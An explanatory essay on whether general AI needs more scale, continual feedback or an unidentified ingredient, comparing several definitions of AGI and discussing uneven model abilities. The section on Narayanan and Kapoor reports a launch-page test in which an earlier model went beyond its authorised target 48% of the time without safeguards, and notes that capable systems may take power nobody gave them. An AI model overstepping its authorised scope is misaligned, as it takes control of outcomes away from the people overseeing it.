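# What general intelligence requires: scale, continuous feedback or something unknown, and the uncertainty about the target

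## The question and the systems it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Researchers dispute the exact meaning, and IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* notes that they have no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. They also disagree about what would produce such a system. Some expect that more computation and data will make today's AI systems general. Others think a general system has to keep learning from the results of its own actions while it is in use. Still others suspect that today's systems lack something nobody has yet identified. All three groups are arguing about the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing how developers make these models and what happens to them afterwards.

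### How developers make a frontier model

Each system is built around a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Every connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can have hundreds of billions of weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's output comes closer to some target. The model's knowledge is stored in these weights, and it comes from training rather than from programmers writing it in.

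The broadest stage is pretraining, in which the target is to predict the next piece of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, states that the smaller models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The resulting base model completes text but does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. If a user types in a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper does.

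Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

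In practice the order is less tidy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RL for reasoning famous, ran a round of imitation, then RL, then imitation on the RL model's own best outputs, then RL again. The K2-Horizon developers added several stages of "mid-training" after pretraining, and finished with extra demonstrations when tests revealed gaps such as unfamiliar harness formats (a harness is the software around a model). Today's models do learn at some length from the results of their own actions, but this happens in a closed period before release, on tasks the developers chose.

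Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. Telling the model that it did a good job does not alter them, as the news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Cost is one reason. Another is that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model racism, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. The weights stay fixed only until the next version, since developers fine-tune models that are already on the market and release successors.

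While it works, a model also has a context, which contains the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and its own intermediate reasoning. Several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. The context is lost when the work ends unless the harness saves it. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it through a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A claim that "AI" cannot do something may therefore be true of a model on its own but false of a system built with it.

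### A correction on Monday

Suppose a wholesaler hires a new clerk and gives an AI model the same work. On Monday each prepares an invoice for a customer in Lyon and leaves out the customer's order number. The manager corrects them both, explaining that this customer does not pay without it.

On Tuesday the clerk puts the number in. By Friday she has probably also noticed that two other customers are fussy in the same way, and started checking the old correspondence before she bills anyone new. Nobody gave her this rule, and she might have trouble stating it.

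The model had the correction in its context for the rest of Monday's session, so the later invoices came out right. Tuesday's session starts with a new context and the same weights as before the correction. If nobody saved anything, the Lyon invoice goes out wrong again. If the harness stored a note and places it in Tuesday's context, the invoice is correct, and to the manager this looks like memory. But the note contains only what somebody, or the model itself, wrote down on Monday. It also takes up room in the context, and the harness has to supply it at the right moment. The model gains an equivalent of the clerk's growing sense for awkward customers only if someone puts it into text.

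The firm can also pay for some training of its own. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of new trainable weights on top of the frozen ones, and Google lets business customers do this with its Gemini models. The change does last until Tuesday, but it requires a separate training run that somebody has to decide on and supply with data. According to Transformer, the technique is adequate for small updates but inadequate for large changes of skill. The developer might also collect Monday's exchange and use it to train the next model, in which case the correction arrives much later, for every customer at once.

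The model has some advantages over the clerk. A stored note does not fade as her memory does. The firm can also give the note to a thousand copies of the model instantly, which it cannot do with what the clerk has learned.

### Three hypotheses

The scale hypothesis holds that more computation, more data and larger models will be enough for general intelligence, with ordinary improvements of method along the way. Its supporters point to scaling laws, the regular improvement in measured performance as these quantities grow, and see no principled reason why this pattern should fail at any particular size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents the case this way; it is a RAND synthesis that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs. The *International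 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since the beginning of 2025, gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from letting models compute for longer on each question. Defenders of the hypothesis can count all of this as scale, which makes it more plausible but also harder to refute.

The continuous-feedback hypothesis starts from what the clerk did between Tuesday and Friday. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Continual learning means adding lasting knowledge and skills without forgetting earlier ones. Neural networks are prone to such forgetting. Continuous feedback is a narrower idea because the system has to learn from a steady stream of signals about its own actions.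 A model that updated its weights every night from the day's newspapers would be learning continually but would get no feedback on its actions.

The remaining hypothesis is that something else is missing. Sutskever's views fit here too. He has described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. He thinks they lack a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how the system's own actions would change it. Others have no candidate for the missing ingredient. The hypothesis is motivated partly by how efficiently humans learn. A teenager in Florida may take the driving test after 50 supervised hours, while the system in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles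 on real roads, and many more in simulation. This comparison suggests that something is missing but doesn't demonstrate it. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, scaling continues to work so well that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop, and the sceptics have mostly a hunch to go on. It is also hard to test for an ingredient that nobody has identified, so the hypothesis gains support mainly as the known candidates fail.

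### Sufficient, necessary, first

People who argue about these hypotheses often confuse three claims that differ in strength. One is that an ingredient is sufficient, so that today's systems would become general if developers added it. Another is that it is necessary, so that no system could be general without it. The most modest is that the first general system will happen to have it. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane had propellers, but propellers were not sufficient for flight, since earlier machines with them had failed to fly, or necessary, since jet aircraft later flew without them.

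The first general system will have every necessary ingredient, but it may also have ingredients that aren't necessary. A single general system without lasting learning would refute the claim that lasting learning is necessary. The claim that scale is sufficient is much harder to refute, because a larger system might succeed after any failure. Each expensive failure would still make that claim matter less, since scale can't produce a general system if nobody can afford the amount required.

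This makes it easier to see who contradicts whom. LeCun denies that scaling language models is sufficient. Patel's complaint is closer to a claim of necessity. Transformer accepts that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready. That is a claim about what comes first, and it could be true even if world models were the better method. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, grants that continual learning matters but denies that it needs a mechanism of its own. He expects continued scaling to yield "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds that language models would have a transformational impact even if they never acquired continual learning, which is not a claim about AGI.

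If scale is not sufficient for general intelligence, it does not follow that continuous feedback is necessary. Suppose that larger and larger language models stop improving in the ways that matter, and a laboratory then adds a world model that has learned from an enormous stock of video how situations unfold. The laboratory completes all the training before release and freezes the weights, and the system can do whatever work people can do. This system needed more than scale, but it did not need continuous feedback. The case is not especially contrived, since Transformer treats world models and reinforcement learning as separable bets, even though LeCun wants to combine them. To make the argument valid, one would have to add that only continuous feedback could supply what scale leaves out, and people who suspect an unknown ingredient do not accept that.

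If continuous feedback is necessary, then scaling up models that lack it cannot be enough. A good argument that feedback is necessary would therefore rule out the scale hypothesis, at least for models that stop learning at release. But even a conclusive failure of scale would leave feedback as only one candidate among several. If a system became general by continuing to learn after release, that would show that scale and feedback together are sufficient, but not that feedback is necessary, because a system with frozen weights might also have become general.

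### The term and what it requires

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each make a confrontation between equal military powers unstable. He used the term for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He did not require such systems to resemble a brain or be conscious, only to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

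Other people popularized the term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too controversial and asked his friends for something better. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but came to think it better than the alternatives, and that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also concedes that the term is imperfect, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is outside some abstract mathematics.

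These weak points affect the question of what AGI requires. Gubrud's definition, for example, uses the word "acquire". If a system may acquire its general knowledge in training and then apply it with fixed weights, the definition leaves open whether AGI needs lasting learning. If the system must acquire knowledge on the job, as the clerk does, then lasting learning is part of what the term means, and no experiment could find an AGI without it. IEEE leans towards the stricter reading because it counts the ability to acquire new skills efficiently as part of generality, though it acknowledges that researchers dispute whether that efficiency must match a human's. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Whether a model with fixed weights, a long context and a good supply of notes could do that work is an empirical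 question.

The sentence "AGI needs continuous feedback" may therefore be true by definition, or it may be a bold prediction about machines. Evidence bears only on the prediction. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains under a shared definition, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, so the dispute is not only about words. Two such people can agree that AGI means the ability to do most paid work but disagree about whether larger models will achieve it.

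## Definitions of general intelligence

Like the two readings of Gubrud's definition, later definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must keep learning after its makers have finished with it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine well-known definitions before proposing its own. In Murray Shanahan's, an AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". In Legg and Goertzel's, it must be able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, but it may have learned them all beforehand. The more technical definitions also differ on this point, and on what a machine should be compared with.

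### Reward across all environments

The most abstract definition, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), makes no reference to humans. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter based it on what informal definitions from experts on human intelligence had in common, and wrote a formula that expresses this ability as a single number.

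Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a game of chess, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

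The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some weighting is necessary because it is impossible to take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it rewards agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but the correct answer on an intelligence test would be 10.

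The formula ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns a great deal of reward in one fairly complex environment but very little anywhere else. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward in which situations would score higher, because this method works a little in a huge number of environments.

However, nobody can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe the environment, but some of these programs may run forever, and no general method can tell which would eventually produce the right output. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that this is "not straightforward".

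A more damaging problem is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. This matters little when measuring the complexity of data, because a translator program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so measurements on the two machines differ by at most a constant. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 30 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

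Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. They choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, regardless of how either would do in other environments. They use similar constructions to prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score on another, while an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest. They concede that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion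 for a natural one. Leike and Hutter call the resulting scores subjective, although Hutter helped invent the measure.

Critics also object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them.

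Legg and Hutter's formula rewards learning, because an agent enters each environment without knowing its rules and has to work them out. The formula places no limits on how the agent does this internally. AIXI bases each action on everything it has seen and done, and never modifies its own decision rule. A model with fixed weights could in principle do the same, as long as its context or stored notes preserved whatever turned out to matter. In practice it would lose reward wherever something important was missing from both.

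### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for a similar time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet argues against measuring skill alone because a developer can produce it at almost any given task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice, and the resulting program may be helpless at everything else.

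To express how far a test differs from practice, Chollet defines the generalisation difficulty of a task:

GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

The solution is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and the training solution is the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training. H(solution) is the length of the shortest description of the solution, and H(solution | training solution) is the length of the shortest description given the training solution. The ratio H(solution | training solution) / H(solution) lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the training solution also performs well enough on the test.

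Suppose a system has to label points on a line. During training, it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" is short and fits both points, but it fails when the test includes −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. On this view, generalising well can require a system to keep information that looked useless during training.

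The full measure divides this difficulty by the sum of the system's relevant prior knowledge and its experience, then averages the result over tasks, weighted by their value. Nobody can compute it exactly either, because it relies on shortest programs. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests, including his own ARC puzzles, and says he does not intend it as the one true definition.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale. Human intelligence looks general to us because we judge it by tasks that humans care about. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They can also barely handle shapes in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that a useful test must compare machines with people on human tasks.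 It should assume only the knowledge that people are apparently born with, which is that objects exist and some of them pursue goals, along with basic ideas of number and geometry. He excludes language and chess because a test-taker could have practised them.

It is unclear whether a model with frozen weights counts as an intelligent system under Chollet's definition. He distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. In his example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the trained network that plays one game is a skill program. By analogy, a laboratory's training process would be the intelligent system, and the chatbot model it releases would be a skill program. One could reply that a language model also picks up new tasks from examples in its context, so the model and its context together form a learning system, with pretraining as its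 prior knowledge. But that prior knowledge covers much of what people have written, and Chollet says that a system with much more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take the test.

Chollet's definition includes learning but does not require a system to retain what it learns. For simplicity, he assumes that a system starts each new task with a blank state. A clerk who remembers on Friday what she learned on Monday would therefore rate no higher than a colleague who learned each job equally fast and then forgot it. He notes that one could extend the framework to lifelong learning.

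*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems fair to me for AGI, because it would be strange for a definition to exclude a system that could already do every human job but learned new ones slowly.

### Levels of performance

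Morris and colleagues measure general intelligence on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. A system at level 1, "Emerging", performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

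A separate dimension, generality, divides narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, which plays Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. A general system is rated at a given level only if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The researchers think "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

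Autonomy has its own scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. It describes how people choose to use a system and does not affect the system's rating. Morris and colleagues likewise rate a system by what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it to do so, since a law or a safety rule might keep a capable system out of use.

Morris and colleagues list learning new tasks, along with knowing when to ask for help, among the "key prerequisites" for generality. But they insist that a definition should concern capabilities rather than mechanisms, and they do not specify how long a new skill must last. A model that masters an unfamiliar card game from instructions in its context has arguably learned a new skill, even if it has to read the instructions again the next day.

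The scale has two weaknesses. The first is that it treats generality as all or nothing, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* offers a graded scale. The second, more serious weakness is that rating a system over "most tasks" requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not provide. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the follow-up to their framework, acknowledges that it is still unclear how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities, and proposes a taxonomy of those abilities to base tests on.

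### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of mental test results. They select ten broad abilities, give each a maximum of 10 points, and adapt human tests to score AI systems. A system must score all 100 points to count as AGI.

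| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics, and the ability to handle sound and images, and none came from long-term memory. The two models have the same retrieval score because both can quickly produce ideas from what they learned in training (4 out of 6 points) but frequently invent facts (0 out of 4).

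The zero for storage is a score for acquiring new memories. Evaluators check whether a system can recall the plot of a film it saw last weekend, reproduce a grocery list, or apply a new accounting format that someone explained earlier in the week. One item, "personalization adherence", matches the invoice for Lyon almost exactly, because the system has to connect a correction with the right situation and keep applying it without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document searches "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness, and argue that these workarounds fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real solution might continually adjust a model's weights. A defender of notes and long contexts could answer that a test should record whether the invoice is right, regardless of how the system produced it.

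The equal weights are the most obvious thing to criticize. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of any dispute about AI, whereas the weighting and the adaptation of the tests are later, discretionary choices. The selection of abilities is also discretionary. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones.

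GPT-5's total depends on how the ten abilities are weighted and combined. If memory storage counted double and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. Without memory storage, it would score 63%. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, a zero on any ability would make the total zero, and both GPT-5 and GPT-4 would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give an argument for something like this last rule when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

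The weights do not affect the definition. Under any weighting, a system scores 100% if and only if it gets full marks in every ability the weighting counts. But the weights do determine how far away AGI appears to be, so we can infer little from "57%" about the remaining time or effort. The requirement of full marks is also severe. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, so presumably many people with university degrees would fail.

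### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this definition regardless of how it learns or whether its abilities resemble ours. The definition also provides a rough measure, because people already put a price on work.

In the charter's definition, "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people spend in them or the wages they earn, and these would give different answers. It is also unclear whether the work includes manual labour. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a definition based on economic value seems to require that a system be deployed before it can qualify. They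 place the charter's standard at their Virtuoso level, well above the Competent level that they think fits most definitions.

Small changes in a definition's wording can considerably change how capable a system must be to qualify. Sarma and colleagues require human-level work but not autonomous pursuit of goals. High-level machine intelligence, the term used in some expert surveys, requires machines to outperform humans at every task.

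Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition. The iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent, and a system might match an educated adult's mind without the specialised know-how of any profession. They use a different name, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete.

A work-based definition does not itself require continual learning, which matters only if jobs like the clerk's turn out to depend on it. Two people who accept the charter's wording can therefore disagree about whether continual learning is necessary, and observing actual jobs could settle the disagreement.

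### GPT-5 against the definitions

GPT-5 is a convenient test case because it is the most recent model with a published profile of this kind. Newer models have overtaken it, but in August 2026 the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave no scores for any later model.

| Definition | Requirement it favours | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Breadth of tasks | Meets it |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Typical skilled performance on most cognitive tasks | Comes close |
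| Hendrycks and colleagues | A human range of abilities without gaps | Fails |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous paid work | Fails |
| Chollet | Fast learning from little experience | Fails if the standard is human efficiency |
| Legg and Hutter | Success in unfamiliar environments | No verdict |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. GPT-5 can do everything those models could, so it also counts as an AGI by their standard.

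It is hard to say whether GPT-5 qualifies as "Competent AGI". Its full marks in reading, writing and mathematics, and its 7 out of 10 for reasoning, suggest that it equals a typical skilled adult on a large share of cognitive tasks. However, those marks are not percentiles, and there is no agreed list of tasks to count. GPT-5 also got no marks for a small part of the reasoning score that tests learning from feedback within a single sitting. In that test, the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right or wrong. Someone who treats the ability to learn new skills as a strict prerequisite would probably keep GPT-5 at "Emerging".

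The profile is only indirect evidence of whether GPT-5 meets the charter's definition, because it measures basic abilities rather than performance in jobs. But a system that has no memory of last week, often invents facts and has weak vision is unlikely to outperform people at *most* work without supervision. Chollet's measure sets no pass mark, but it counts heavily against GPT-5 in a comparison with a person, because GPT-5 needed far more text to acquire its skills than anyone could read in a lifetime. Legg and Hutter's scale also has no threshold, and no one can compute GPT-5's position on it.

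The definitions disagree about how much the same advance would count as progress towards AGI. If a laboratory gave GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory and changed nothing else, its total under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would rise from 57 to 67, and it would no longer have what they consider perhaps its most significant deficit. The memory would not raise its score on Chollet's measure as long as each task starts from a blank state. Under the charter, the memory would matter only to the extent that forgetting had kept GPT-5 from doing people's jobs.

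### A definition in a contract

The definition of AGI had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's early investments gave it rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, and would have done so under its own loosely worded definition. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit figure, but it measures commercial success, and a sufficiently popular narrow product could reach it.

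OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the panel's decision. The published terms did not specify which definition the panel should apply. Experts who favoured the definition in OpenAI's charter and experts who favoured one based on a cognitive profile could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system.

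In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their contract again. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. At least this part of the contract therefore no longer depends on a definition of AGI.

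## Claims that the target does not exist or has been reached

Some researchers would drop the concept of AGI from research, planning and contracts because they think it is too vague to serve as a goal. Others think the concept is clear enough and that current models already qualify as AGI. If either group is right, there is little point in asking what today's systems still need to become general.

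### Whether people are general

LeCun belongs to the first group. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues against the usual model for general intelligence, the human mind. It agrees with Chollet that human intelligence looks general only by human standards, and concludes that nobody should call it general. It argues that evolution made people good at what survival required and left them poor at nearly everything else. Walking is easy for people and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, so on this view he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it.

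Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis holds that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

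Neither argument is strong. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. As for the other argument, almost all possible problems have no learnable pattern and no use to anyone, so it hardly matters that people can't solve them. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition mainly because it applies that word to a human range of abilities. Calling the same target "the cognitive range of a well-educated adult" would remove this objection and leave the target as definite as before. They also object that a human target leaves out useful things no human can do.

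Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the capacity to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They favour specialists, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But "any task humans can do" is as broad as the targets they criticize. Measuring speed across tasks also requires someone to decide which tasks count, and they leave "utility" undefined. The charter's "economically valuable work" has the same problem. They also don't specify when the learning must happen, so a laboratory that could quickly train a new specialist for each task, and then freeze its weights, might meet their definition without any continuous feedback.

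### A poor goal and a poor milestone

One can also object to AGI as a goal without denying that it is possible. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the shared term gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build. They also think the term encourages bad science, since no experiment can refute a claim about something nobody has specified. Developers build up what the paper calls "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends replacing AGI with many specific goals.

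This is a good argument against vague goals, but it applies less to people who say exactly what they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with examining the disagreements openly. Specific goals also encourage the narrow, purpose-built systems that Chollet warned about, so a long list of successes might reveal little about how a system would handle a task not on the list.

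Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, focus more on what would happen after AGI was built. They expect neither an unmistakable moment of success nor immediate consequences, whereas the Manhattan Project had both. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why AI should be quicker. They also argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, not a property of a machine. If society never lets AI systems run large medical experiments on people, no AI system will do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

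Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to risk. They argue that capability belongs to the system, but power, the ability to change things in the world, depends on what people allow the system to do. This distinction is useful but less clear than they suggest, because a sufficiently capable system may take some power that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that people chose the safeguards. They also concede that self-improving AI systems could produce sudden effects, though they note that definitions of AGI do not single out such systems.

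So their argument supports a narrower claim than the one in their title. A business or a government would learn little about what to do next from a company's announcement of AGI, but a particular ability could still have sudden effects when it arrives.

### Jaggedness

Soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use tools while reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a far more competent successor with the same design. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it might satisfy several definitions of AGI. But it would probably fail badly at many real tasks, and it could not learn skills from experience unless its developer retrained it.

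Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI, called o3 a "jagged AGI", meaning that it is expert at some tasks but poor at others that people find easy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has collected examples of models that solve hard problems but draw five hands when asked for three or can't label the parts of an elephant. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also calls current models "very jagged". People's abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways, and someone who can write a legal contract can nearly always count hands.

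A single overall score can hide most of this. OpenAI's launch page gives the following results for Astra and its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Multi-step office workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
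| Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Exploiting flaws from the previous three months | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Astra's score on the composite index barely rose, although its score for office workflows more than doubled and its score for scientific computing nearly tripled. The index may not include those tests, or losses elsewhere may have offset the gains. In the last two rows, Astra's score falls from 100% on the older set of flaws to 39% on the newer set, which OpenAI built because models might have encountered the older flaws before. The newer flaws may also be harder. These percentages do not show how Astra compares with people, since 41% on a workflow test could be better or worse than an office worker's score.

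Averages can mislead even when every score is accurate. Suppose that preparing an invoice takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils it. One system gets each step right 90% of the time. Another always gets the first nine right and the tenth wrong. Both average 90%. If the first system's mistakes are independent, it produces a correct invoice about 35% of the time when working alone, while the second never does. If a clerk takes over the tenth step, the first system succeeds about 39% of the time and the second succeeds every time. Which system is better for a firm therefore depends on whether it wants to replace the clerk or help her.

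Very high ability in one area may be enough to make a model dangerous. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" on its own scale for cybersecurity, and being bad at drawing would not make the model any less dangerous in that area.

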